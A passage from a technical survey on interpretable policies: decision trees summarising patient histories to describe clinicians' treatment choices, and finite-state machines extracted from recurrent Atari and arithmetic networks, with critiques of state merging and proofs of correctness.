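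The tree is therefore better understood as a new controller that the network helped to train. It may well be the better one to use, but it would need safeguards, since in one episode it briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit. To learn how the network chooses actions, one would fit the tree to the network's most likely actions instead of random draws, include calm situations as well as stressful ones, and examine the episodes in which the tree survives and the network doesn't.

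## Summarizing patient histories to describe treatment decisions

When choosing a treatment, a clinician considers the patient's earlier symptoms, the drugs already taken and how well they worked. Hospitals and disease registries record much of this, so researchers can fit a readable policy to the recorded decisions. The teacher is a large group of clinicians, known only through their records, instead of a trained controller. As with a network, the task is to find a few features of a long history that are enough to predict the action.

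Clinicians' decisions are in some ways harder to describe than a network's. Researchers can't use DAgger because the records are fixed. Two clinicians may treat the same patient differently, so no model can match every decision. Clinicians may also act on unrecorded information, whereas researchers can look up every input a network received.

### Five visits as four features

A hypothetical patient has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The patient has been taking a conventional drug, and the clinician can also prescribe two newer types, TNF inhibitors and JAK inhibitors. A higher disease activity score means the arthritis is worse.

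| Visit | Activity score | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | TNF inhibitor |
| 2 | 25 | TNF inhibitor |
| 3 | 12 | TNF inhibitor |
| 4 | 9 | TNF inhibitor |
| 5 | 24 | JAK inhibitor |

Four features could summarize this history just before the fifth decision: the current score (24), the last treatment (TNF inhibitor), the number of earlier visits at which the clinician prescribed a TNF inhibitor (4) and the average score so far (19.6). A short tree, meant as an illustration and not a treatment guideline, could use them as follows.

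1. If the current score is at most 10, continue the last treatment.
2. Otherwise, if the last treatment was not a TNF inhibitor, prescribe one.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had fewer than three prescriptions of a TNF inhibitor, continue it.
4. Otherwise, switch to a JAK inhibitor if the average score is above 15, and continue the TNF inhibitor if not.

This tree has four tests and five leaves and matches all five decisions. The count is essential because at visits 2 and 5 the patient has almost the same score and the same last treatment, but the clinician continues the drug at one visit and replaces it at the other.

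The four features do not record the order of events. A second patient with the same treatments and scores of 9, 12, 25, 28 and 24 would reach the same leaf at visit 5, although the first patient responded to the drug and then relapsed, while the second got worse on it. If clinicians treat these two patients differently, the tree needs another feature.

### How much history is enough

Matsson and colleagues tested such summaries on four sets of records in their 2024 study.

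| Condition | Patients | Decision | Options | Median number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Alzheimer's disease | 1,605 | Whether to order an MRI scan | 2 | 3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | Which class of drug to prescribe | 8 | 5 |
| Sepsis, in intensive care | 20,932 | Doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure | 25 | 13 |
| Chronic lung disease (COPD), in intensive care | 7,977 | Doses of fluids and sedatives | 25 | 18 |

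The hand-made summaries combined up to four kinds of information: the current observations, the previous treatment, totals over the whole history (such as how often a patient had received a certain drug) and details of one or two earlier steps. In separate runs, the researchers replaced the totals with averages or maximums. They fitted decision trees and logistic regressions, which are weight matrices, to each summary. For the Alzheimer's data, they also fitted risk scores, which add up a few whole-number points.

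Other models received the full history and learned to summarize it. One was a recurrent neural network, which updates a vector of numbers at each step and is not readable. Another, the prototype network, also summarizes the history with a recurrent network, but predicts by comparing that summary with those of a few typical patients. A third was the recurrent decision tree from *POETREE*.

The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), in percent. For a yes-or-no decision such as ordering a scan, AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher chance of a scan to a random visit with one than to a random visit without one. Random guessing scores 50.

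| Input | Model | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observations | Tree | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Previous treatment | Tree | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Both | Tree | 54.3 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Both, plus totals | Tree | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, plus two earlier steps | Tree | 65.3 | 96.4 | 92.6 | 96.8 |
| Full history | Prototype network | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
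| Full history | Recurrent tree | 62.8 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| Full history | Recurrent network | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

The current observations, the previous treatment and the totals were enough for the tree, since adding two earlier steps changed its score by at most 0.3 points. Logistic regression on the same inputs scored 65.3, 96.1, 91.9 and 94.7, close to the tree except on COPD.

On sepsis, the tree still trails the recurrent network by 3.4 points. The summary could be omitting useful information, or a tree could be a poor way to represent the rule. An ordinary neural network given the same summary scored 95.3, only 0.4 points below the recurrent network, so most of the gap comes from the tree rather than the features. In the Alzheimer's data, by contrast, the neural network scored 65.8 on the summary, so the features account for about 2 of the 3 points in the gap.

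The Alzheimer's scores are low for every model. Matsson and colleagues suggest this may be because institutions and clinicians differ in when they order scans. The kind of summary also matters most for Alzheimer's. The tree scored 65.0 with totals, 58.2 with averages and 54.4 with maximums. Totals may work better because each visit falls into one of three severity categories, so the three category counts add up to the patient's number of visits. That number can't be recovered from averages or maximums, and it would help to predict scans if they tend to follow a schedule.

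### What high scores can hide

For arthritis, a model that uses only the previous treatment scores 94.7, mainly because most patients stay on the same drug. A model can therefore score well while explaining little about why clinicians change a treatment, which is probably what a reader wants to know.

Matsson and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on arthritis data for each of four summaries of patient history, and scored them only at visits where the patient switched treatment. A nearly optimal tree needed about 30 leaves, or 29 tests. They consider a tree of this size hard to understand as a whole, though each path through it is fairly short. They ran this experiment on only one split of the data, so the number of leaves is approximate.

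Similarly, in sepsis, the previous treatment predicts later decisions well but early ones poorly, perhaps because patients stabilize and clinicians repeat what worked. It also predicts less well for patients whose condition changes quickly. Logistic regression on the previous treatment scored 10.5% below the prototype network in the group whose warning scores fell fastest and 9.2% below it in the group whose scores rose fastest, compared with about 7% in two more stable groups. Adding current observations and totals reduced the gap to about 3% in all four groups.

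Such gaps matter when researchers use the model to evaluate a new treatment policy from old records. A common method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatments the new policy would also have chosen. For each recorded treatment, it divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the clinicians' policy, then multiplies these ratios over all steps. If the model gives each recorded treatment a probability of 0.9, dividing by it over ten steps multiplies the weight by 2.9. At 0.8, the factor is 9.3. A few patients can then dominate the estimate. In the arthritis data, these products grew much faster with coarse summaries than when totals were included.

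### Predicting the change first

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) show that an ordinary decision tree for arthritis treatment splits on the previous treatment near the top, then repeats the same medical rules in the branch for each drug. To address this, they use two trees instead. The first predicts whether the patient will switch treatments, and the second, trained only on switches, predicts the new treatment.

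The method combines the trees by removing the previous treatment from the second tree's predictions and rescaling the rest to sum to 100%. Suppose the first tree gives a patient on a TNF inhibitor a 20% chance of switching, and the second tree assigns 50% to TNF inhibitors, 30% to JAK inhibitors and 20% to a third class. Removing TNF inhibitors and rescaling gives 60% for JAK inhibitors and 40% for the third class. Multiplying these by the 20% chance of switching gives final probabilities of 12% and 8%, with 80% for staying on the TNF inhibitor.

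The two trees are easier to read because each covers only one question. The group also uses them to propose policies, such as always choosing the most common treatment in a leaf. Such a policy stays close to current practice, so old records can give a reasonably reliable estimate of how well it would work. In arthritis and sepsis, the estimates for such policies were better on average than for current practice.

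Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, also predict first whether something changes and then in which direction. ECMO machines add oxygen to the blood of patients whose heart or lungs are failing. The records cover only 78 children, for an average of 215 hours each. The researchers consider the full history intractable to model and likely to cause overfitting with so few patients, so they keep only 48 values per hour: the current level of 23 variables, the change in each over the last hour, the type of ECMO and whether the child is on the machine.

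The records don't include the clinicians' actions, so the researchers infer them from changes in four variables. For example, an action counts as "increase" when the blood's oxygen pressure rises by more than 25 mmHg in an hour. This is a weak point because clinicians directly set only one of the variables, the oxygen concentration of the supplied gas. The other three are measurements of the patient. A child's oxygen pressure can change without any intervention, so the models partly predict the course of the illness.

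None of the three models in the study is readable. The most accurate one, TabPFN, is a large network trained in advance on artificial tables. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues find where the models disagree with the clinicians by fitting trees, with at most three tests per path, to the models' errors. One area of disagreement over the oxygen setting was concentrations above 36% that had changed only modestly in the last hour. Trees like these could also show where a readable policy differs from a network, which may be more useful than a single fidelity score.

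### A decision tree with its own memory

The recurrent tree in *POETREE* learns what to remember instead of relying on a hand-made summary. One tree both predicts the action and updates the memory, which is a vector of eight numbers in the Alzheimer's task. At each visit it works as follows:

1. Every test computes a weighted sum of the memory and the current observations, and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch.
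2. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.
3. The most probable leaf supplies the action probabilities, the memory for the next visit and a prediction of the next observations.

Training penalizes each leaf for giving a low probability to the clinician's action, in proportion to the probability of reaching that leaf. It also penalizes wrong predictions of the next observations. The program starts with a small tree and splits one leaf at a time, keeping each split if it improves results on separate validation data. Finally, it prunes branches that patients rarely reach.

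Tests on weighted sums are hard to read, so the researchers simplify them afterwards. For a given patient and visit, they calculate the memory's contribution, add it to the constant, and keep only the observation with the largest weight. For example, if the test is 3 × severity + memory − 2 > 0, it becomes severity > 0.5 when the memory is 0.5, and severity > 0.9 when the memory is −0.7. This gives a simple tree for each visit, with thresholds that depend on the patient's past.

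In the Alzheimer's data, the resulting policy orders no further scans for a healthy patient unless signs of impairment appear. It orders scans for a patient with questionable impairment and a shrunken hippocampus (a brain region important for memory), and stops ordering them once dementia is clear. This resembles published guidelines, in which scans serve to confirm a diagnosis.

The researchers compared four ways of handling a patient's history. Five British clinicians rated how understandable each one was on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model identifies the visits with a scan.

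| Memory | Parameters | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 9.3 | 0.72 |
| Recurrent network, then a tree for the action | 253 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| One tree for the memory, another for the action | 167 | 6.3 | 0.80 |
| One tree for both | 122 | 8.3 | 0.82 |

The tree without memory is the easiest to understand but predicts poorly. Its AUROC is 0.53, close to chance, so 0.72 is probably near chance in the last column. The single recurrent tree has an AUROC of 0.62 and a recurrent network has 0.59, a difference within the margin of error.

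The ratings are encouraging, but they come from only five clinicians, who rated their own understanding without having to predict any decisions. A fully recurrent policy, with no tree, scored 0.3 out of 10. The clinicians were shown that policy as a table of raw memory numbers and the recurrent tree as a series of flow charts, so the presentation may explain part of the difference.

*POETREE* acknowledges that the memory vector itself may not be interpretable, and clinicians raised the same limitation in their feedback. In the version in the table, each leaf stores a fixed vector, so after a visit the memory can have only as many values as there are leaves. The vector's eight numbers therefore record only which leaf the patient reached last. In this respect, the tree closely resembles machines that store history as a few discrete nodes. A reader could replace the vector with the name of the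 leaf, but would still have to work out which histories lead to that leaf.

An artificial task in the same paper shows how little memory can be enough. The simulated clinician treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. Four leaves could express this rule:

| Leaf | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | The current test is positive | Treat |
| B | The test is negative and the last leaf was A | Treat |
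| C | The test is negative and the last leaf was B | Treat |
| D | Any other case | Don't treat |

A small tree with fixed vectors can express the rule, but the researchers found it difficult to train one on this task. They instead used leaves that compute the new memory from the old one, which fits the data almost perfectly but no longer limits the memory to a few values.

They also use the Alzheimer's policy to flag suspicious decisions. At 8.4% of visits, the model assigned a 90% probability to a scan that the clinician didn't order, and they suggest that some of these decisions may be mistakes. But even if the model's probabilities are accurate, one in ten predictions made at 90% will be wrong, so many of these visits may be ordinary exceptions.

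### Hand-made or learned

In the 2024 comparison, trees given hand-made summaries did better than recurrent trees. On the Alzheimer's data, an ordinary tree with totals scored 65.0, against 62.8 for the recurrent tree. In the other three tasks, the recurrent tree did worse than a tree given only the previous treatment.

These scores are also for the less readable version of the recurrent tree. Matsson and colleagues left out the simplification step because it "drastically reduced" performance. In the original paper, simplification lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 74.7% on the Alzheimer's data, and from 79.9% to 75.9% when predicting antibiotic prescriptions. The original tasks had few observed variables, though, and according to *POETREE*, the approximation gets worse as their number grows.

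The recurrent trees might do better with more tuning. The 2024 study tried five random settings per model and data split, and the original researchers describe the training as unreliable, with some runs that never improve. Still, totals and the previous treatment are the better starting point for a readable description because they are easy to compute and understand.

Other learned summaries did better. The prototype network came within 1.3 points of the recurrent network on every task. In contextualized policy recovery, a recurrent network sets the parameters of a simple model for each patient and visit. This method had the highest Alzheimer's score, at 68.7. Both methods give readable reasons for an individual decision, but an unreadable network still produces those reasons from the patient's history.

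### Why a small tree may need the past

So far, history has mattered because the current observations are incomplete. But a small tree can benefit from history even when the current state contains everything relevant, as Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*. They design new rules for allocating ventilators rather than describe existing decisions, but the result also applies to redescriptions.

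In their example, restated here in terms of a patient, the patient starts in state A or B with equal probability. From A, the patient moves to state C with probability 0.9, and from B to state D with probability 0.9. In all other cases the patient moves to E. The clinician then chooses between two treatments:

| State | Cost of treatment 1 | Cost of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
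| E | 0 | 0 |

An unrestricted policy uses the current state to give treatment 1 in C and treatment 2 in D, so its cost is zero. If the tree is so small that C, D and E share one leaf, a policy that always gives the same treatment in that leaf has an average cost of 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, whichever treatment it gives. If the choice may also depend on the starting state, the policy can give treatment 1 after A and treatment 2 after B, and the cost is zero again because the starting state distinguishes C from D.

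One more test, separating C from D, would work equally well. History helps here only because the size limit rules that test out.

Adding a history feature may therefore help a small tree match a network better, even if the network reads only the latest observation. A history feature in a redescription is not evidence that the network has a memory. The previous treatment may play a similar role in the clinical models. It predicts the next treatment partly because clinicians tend to continue what they started, but perhaps also because it reflects facts about the patient that the records omit. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

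Grand-Clément and colleagues show that finding the best tree is NP-hard here too, even with a single decision to make. In that case, choosing the best action for each leaf is easy once the tests are fixed. They cite a proof that this choice becomes NP-hard in problems about when to stop with two or more decisions.

The researchers fit the trees backwards, starting with the last decision. They compute the expected costs of using that tree, then use these costs to fit the tree for the decision before. Fitting a tree to the best unrestricted policy at each decision point would be simpler, but each of that policy's decisions is best only if the later ones also follow it, and the fitted trees change those later decisions. The researchers leave out trees that depend on the full history as impractical. However, their description of a patient's state includes whether organ failure has improved or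 worsened since the last assessment, which is a small hand-made summary of the past.

The researchers tested the method on 807 COVID-19 patients who received ventilators at a New York hospital system in spring 2020, of whom 543 died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the researchers simulated a shortage with 180 machines and assumed that nearly every patient denied one would die.

| Rule | Average deaths | Above the recorded 543 |
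|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Trees using the organ-failure score | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best unrestricted policy for the same model | 568.5 | 25.5 |

In a shortage, the trees exclude patients who score at least 11 at the first assessment or at least 10 at a later one. Keeping the trees this simple leads to about six more deaths than the unrestricted policy, though they still do better than the official guidelines. Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, because the simulation uses the same patients whose data shaped the trees, while the state wrote its guidelines in 2015. Adding age to the trees increased the number of deaths. The researchers suspect that the extra detail left too few patients in each of the model's states to estimate their outcomes.

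## Recurrent game-playing networks reduced to finite-state machines

The memory of the recurrent tree in *POETREE* can take only a few values, one for each leaf. Most recurrent networks have no such limit, because their memory is a vector of real numbers. In the Atari players described below, several layers turn the screen into a list of features f. A recurrent layer then computes the next memory from f and the old memory h, as h′ = δ(f, h), and a final layer maps h′ to an action. The memory consists of 32 numbers with no stated meaning, which hold everything the network retains about earlier screens.

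In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) hypothesize that a recurrent network's memory vector often encodes only a few distinct facts. If so, a machine with a small number of memory states could replace the vector.

### Moore machines and how to shrink them

The extracted machines are Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each labelled with one action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation symbol. The machine reads a symbol, moves to the next state and takes that state's action.

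For a small example, take a shorter version of the artificial clinical rule from *POETREE*: treat the patient if either of the last two tests was positive. An extraction program might produce this machine:

| State | Action | Next state after a positive test | Next state after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Treat | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Treat | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Don't treat | 2 | 5 |
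| 5 | Don't treat | 1 | 4 |

Duplicate states can be found by grouping the states by action, which gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and then checking whether all the states in a group move to the same group after the same test result. After a negative test, states 1 and 2 move to state 3, where the action is to treat, but state 3 moves to state 4, where it isn't, so state 3 needs its own group. Another round of checks finds no further differences, so the smallest equivalent machine has the three states {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}. In these states, respectively, the last test was positive, only the test before it was positive, and neither was positive.

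Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols. If a third test result, "borderline", led to the same next state as "positive" from every state, the two results could share one symbol.

### Making the memory discrete

The researchers turn memory vectors into states using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a short code and then reconstructs the vector from it. In their version, the quantized bottleneck, every number in the code is −1, 0 or 1. A code of 64 such numbers has 3⁶⁴ (about 3.4 × 10³⁰) possible values, but only the codes that occur when the policy runs become memory states, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains. In Pong, there were fewer than 400 of these states.

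Rounding makes training harder because a small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The usual workaround, which works well here, is to treat the rounding step during training as if it passed changes straight through. The researchers also wanted the code to use zero often enough, so they compute each number before rounding as 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0. An input of 0.3 gives 0.08, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary tanh.

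The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train a recurrent network as usual, run it, and record its features and memory vectors. For Atari, 30% of the actions in the later part of each run are random, to make the recordings more varied.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memory vectors and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that features and memory pass through the discrete codes at every step.
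4. If the score drops, fine-tune the new network to match the original's action probabilities on the recorded runs.
5. Run the result, treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct feature code as an observation symbol, and enter every observed transition in a table.
6. Merge equivalent states and symbols.

Training a discrete network from scratch would avoid the first four steps, but Koul and colleagues could not get such networks to play Atari well.

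### Tests with known answers

They first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In the Mode Counter tasks, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the controller earns its reward only if it names the right mode at every step. It observes a number between 0 and 1. At some steps, the quarter of the range the number falls in reveals the mode, and at others the number is noise.

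Three versions require different kinds of memory. In Amnesia, every number reveals the mode. In Blind, the numbers never reveal the mode, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the controller can track the mode by counting steps. In Tracker, a number reveals the mode only when a new mode begins, so the controller has to remember the mode and count steps until the next change. The table covers four runs per task, with codes of different lengths.

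| Task | States before merging | States after merging | Symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10 (three runs), 50 (one run) | 4 |

(For one Blind run, the paper lists 5 states before merging and 10 after. This must be a misprint, since merging can't add states.)

In 11 of the 12 runs, the result was the smallest correct machine. The exception was the Tracker run that used the shortest codes. Its machine was 98% accurate but had 50 states, five times as many as necessary. Each autoencoder worked perfectly when inserted alone, but their errors added up when both were in place. Merging preserves such errors, because two states that should be duplicates remain separate if one of them leads to a mistake.

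The same thing happened with the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. The fifth grammar accepts a string if it has an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states, one for each combination of even and odd. With a 16-number code, the method found 316 states and merged them into the correct four. With an 8-number code, accuracy was 96% and 115 of 192 states remained after merging.

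The sixth grammar accepts a string if the numbers of zeros and ones differ by a multiple of three. Three states are enough to track the remainder, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The network was only 99% accurate on this grammar, so the additional states may correctly describe its mistakes, which a three-state machine for the grammar would leave out.

### From hundreds of states to a handful

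For Atari, nobody knew in advance what the machines should look like. The researchers trained networks on six games and extracted four machines from each, again with codes of different lengths.

| Game | Network's score | Machines' scores | States before merging | States after merging | Symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
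| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |

The smallest Pong machine has 3 states and 10 symbols, reduced from 373 states and 372 symbols, and still wins with a perfect score.

In Breakout, the finite-state machine lost almost half of the network's score. After the player clears the first wall of bricks, the game continues only when the player presses the fire button, which the machine doesn't do, so the game times out. This moment is so rare that it hardly affects an autoencoder's average reconstruction error, so training does little to preserve the information the network needs there. VIPER's weights address a similar problem for decision trees. Koul and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train autoencoders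 to capture such rare but critical states.

The results include only scores, not how often a machine and its network choose the same action, so the equal scores in Pong don't show that the machine plays the way the network does.

### Reacting, counting or both

Koul and colleagues found the same three patterns of memory use in the Atari machines as in the artificial tasks. In the three-state Pong machine, a given observation symbol always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state, so the latest observation alone determines the action. They conclude that this policy needs no memory, as in the artificial task Amnesia.

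The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation symbol, so their actions depend only on the time step, as in Blind. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy plays a fixed opening and then repeats a fixed loop of actions, which is not obvious from watching it play. The evidence that the Bowling policy ignores the screen is strong. The autoencoder gave every screen the same code even before any merging, so the recurrent layer received identical features at every step, and the score still stayed at 60 without fine-tuning.

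The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations.

These machines are only partly readable, except where the screen plays no role. A reader can follow the arrows between states but can't tell from a label like "symbol 7" what has to be on the screen. Computing the symbol still requires the network's image layers and the encoder. Koul and colleagues leave the interpretation of symbols and states to future work. In the terms used for trees and weight matrices, they have simplified g, but φ is still a neural network.

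The states can have clear meanings if the policy provides them. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) applies the method to a policy that switches between short readable programs, so each state is the name of a program. The observations that trigger a switch are still unnamed codes. It is easier to write readable conditions for the arrows when the controller's inputs are already named quantities, which decision trees can test directly.

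### Why the smallest machine can mislead

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, question this way of reading the machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They trained new networks and found that merging puts very different situations into the same state. In a minimized machine for Ms. Pac-Man, one state covers an early screen full of rewards, a screen with no ghost nearby, a screen with a ghost very close and a screen near the end of the game. Merging only has to preserve the machine's actions, so it can combine states with different meanings.

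Merging states can also make a policy look more responsive than it is. Danesh and colleagues call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. Before merging, one of their Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points, so it followed a fixed sequence of actions. After merging, it had three states, all of them decision points. A reader who saw only the merged machine would wrongly conclude that the policy responds to the screen at every step.

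A likely cause is that most of the table is empty. A table with 373 states and 372 symbols has 138,756 entries, and the program fills in only the transitions that it observes. The merging algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite is designed for tables with gaps, and it may fill them in whatever way allows the most merging. Suppose a controller presses up, up, down and down in an endless loop, and each of the four steps has its own screen:

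| State | Action | Only symbol observed | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | p | 2 |
| 2 | Up | q | 3 |
| 3 | Down | r | 4 |
| 4 | Down | s | 1 |

The recorded runs fill 4 of the 16 entries. Merging the four symbols into one and keeping the four states gives a clock. Another option is to merge the states that share an action and let p and s always lead to "up" and q and r to "down". The result is a two-state machine that appears to react to the screen and to need no memory. Both machines reproduce every recorded step.

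According to *The current approaches to state minimization*, the smallest machine is not unique when the state table has missing entries, and finding one is much harder than for a complete table. Pfleeger proved in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* (1973) that deciding whether such a machine can be reduced to a given number of states is NP-complete for two common techniques.

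Koul and colleagues' Pong machine may be an example of this. It seems to play perfectly from single frames, although one frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The game is deterministic, so the same rallies recur, and a single frame can be enough to identify the current point in the sequence. The artificial tasks would not have revealed this problem, because their tables have at most a few hundred entries and random observations fill many of them.

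### Starting from the unmerged machine

Danesh and colleagues therefore analyse the large machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each chain of states without decision points with a single arrow, and merge multiple arrows between the same two states into one. Loops that the policy always passes through in the same way become part of the chain. The policy doesn't change, and the decision points remain visible.

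They then examine what each decision depends on. They take two screens that lead from a decision point to different next states and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the two screens' codes. These contributions add up to the total difference in the encoder's output before rounding.

Finally, they test whether a decision point matters by removing its branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the removal is permanent. The table shows one machine per task.

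| Task | States | Decision points | After removing branches | After merging instead | Score before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 21, 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 100, 100 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 60, 60 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 3,060, 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 2,580, 2,580 |
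| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1, −80.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 180.4, 172.2 |

Every Atari machine could keep its score without any decision points. Before these were removed, a second Pong machine chose between three loops of actions at the start of each round, although one loop would have been enough. The pixels that mattered were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play, but the two screens that the researchers compared were almost identical. The ball's starting position differed slightly between odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate loop for each case. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

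They repeated the analysis with networks trained by another algorithm, R2D2. Most of these scored far higher, including about 381,000 points in Seaquest, and again no decision points remained.

This is good evidence against inferring a network's strategy from the pixels it is sensitive to. It is weaker evidence that the networks don't use the screen, since the driver in the comparison does use the temperature and the second Pong network does respond to the ball's position. Removing a branch changes the policy, and the test measures only whether the score is maintained. It therefore shows that observations are unnecessary for the score, but not how closely the changed policy matches the original.

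The games were also deterministic. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that some fixed script always exists in such a game, although a network does not have to learn one. The pruned Space Invaders machine still has more than 1,300 states, so its script may be little more than a recording of one game. One could test whether a network depends on the screen by showing it the wrong screens and checking whether its actions change.

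In Atari games with randomness, the method produced large machines in which different episodes shared few states. It is unclear from the results whether the method works poorly in these games or the networks have memorized many scripts and follow the one that best fits the current screen.

CartPole and Acrobot start from random positions, and their policies need observations. They are the most readable cases because the observations are named physical quantities. Acrobot is a hanging arm with two links and a motor at the joint between them, and the goal is to swing its tip up to a given height. The pruned machine mostly alternates between two states. One applies a torque of −1 until the second joint's velocity turns positive, and the other applies +1 until the first joint's velocity turns positive. Each reversal adds to the swing. These conditions are approximate because the researchers read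 them from plots. LunarLander's machine, with 184 remaining decision points, was too complex to describe concisely.

### Extracted machines with proofs

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted finite-state machines from networks that do arithmetic and proved that the machines are correct for inputs of any length. The networks work on a grid of symbols. At each step, the network reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there and moves. It learns by imitating a hand-written program without seeing the program's memory states. Because the symbols it reads, such as 0, 1 and +, are already discrete, only its memory needs to be made discrete.

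The main networks update their memory by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the symbol. Papazov and colleagues use two methods to turn this memory into states. The first groups memory vectors that are less than a distance ε apart or are linked by a chain of vectors, each less than ε from the next. If vectors in the same group lead to different actions after the same symbol, the program halves ε and starts again. When it later merges states, it treats a missing transition as a difference, which prevents merges that would turn a clock into a policy that seems to react.

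The second method works for networks whose matrices contain probabilities. Further training adds a penalty of 1 − Σp² for each column, which is 0.54 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but only 0.04 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. As the penalty gets stronger, each column approaches a single 1 with zeros elsewhere. The largest entry in each column then gives the next state.

| Task | Expert's states | States from grouping | States from probabilities |
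|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Simulating any Turing machine | 15 | 44 | 28 |

The machines are larger than the experts but take the same actions. Each proof divides the expert's procedure into phases, such as "seek the separator" or "propagate a carry", and assigns the extracted states to them. The proof for the 22-state addition machine has 27 phases and requires checking 50 transitions. If both controllers start in the same phase and every transition takes both to the same next phase, they agree on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, the researchers verified them, and programs check the transitions.

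The phases also give the states meanings, which the states of the Atari machines lacked. State 18 of the addition machine, for example, carries a digit. If the machine reads a 1 in this state, it writes 0, moves left and stays in state 18. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and leaves the state. But the researchers could label the state because they already had the expert's algorithm, and nobody has one for a network that learned to play Breakout by trial and error.

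The proofs show that the extracted machines match the experts, but a redescription has to match the network. To extend the result to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further assumption for each method. For the grouping method, they assume that no additional run would ever change the extracted machine. For the other, they assume that the network's memory always stays close to a single state, however long the calculation. Tests support both assumptions but don't prove them. For example, the machine for simulating Turing machines stopped changing after 23 of 100 sampled runs.

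After training on numbers of at most three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake in about 50 million steps. But the researchers proved that no general method can calculate a test length that would guarantee agreement on all longer inputs. They built a 14-state controller that matches the binary-addition expert on every input of the lengths used in training but stops too early on longer ones.

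## Small controllers extracted from recurrent networks and checked against a model

Papazov and colleagues could prove their extracted machines correct because they had expert programs to compare them with. Most learned policies have no expert program to compare with, but an exact model of the environment may exist. With that model, one can calculate how well an extracted machine performs even if nobody knows the best policy.

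*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Lexpop. Lexpop first trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning to act in a simulated POMDP. It then extracts a finite-state controller that imitates the network. Finally, a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a model, calculates the controller's value. Depending on the task, this value is the expected return or the probability of reaching a target.

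These controllers can act at random. For each combination of memory node and observation, a table gives the probability of every action and of every next node.

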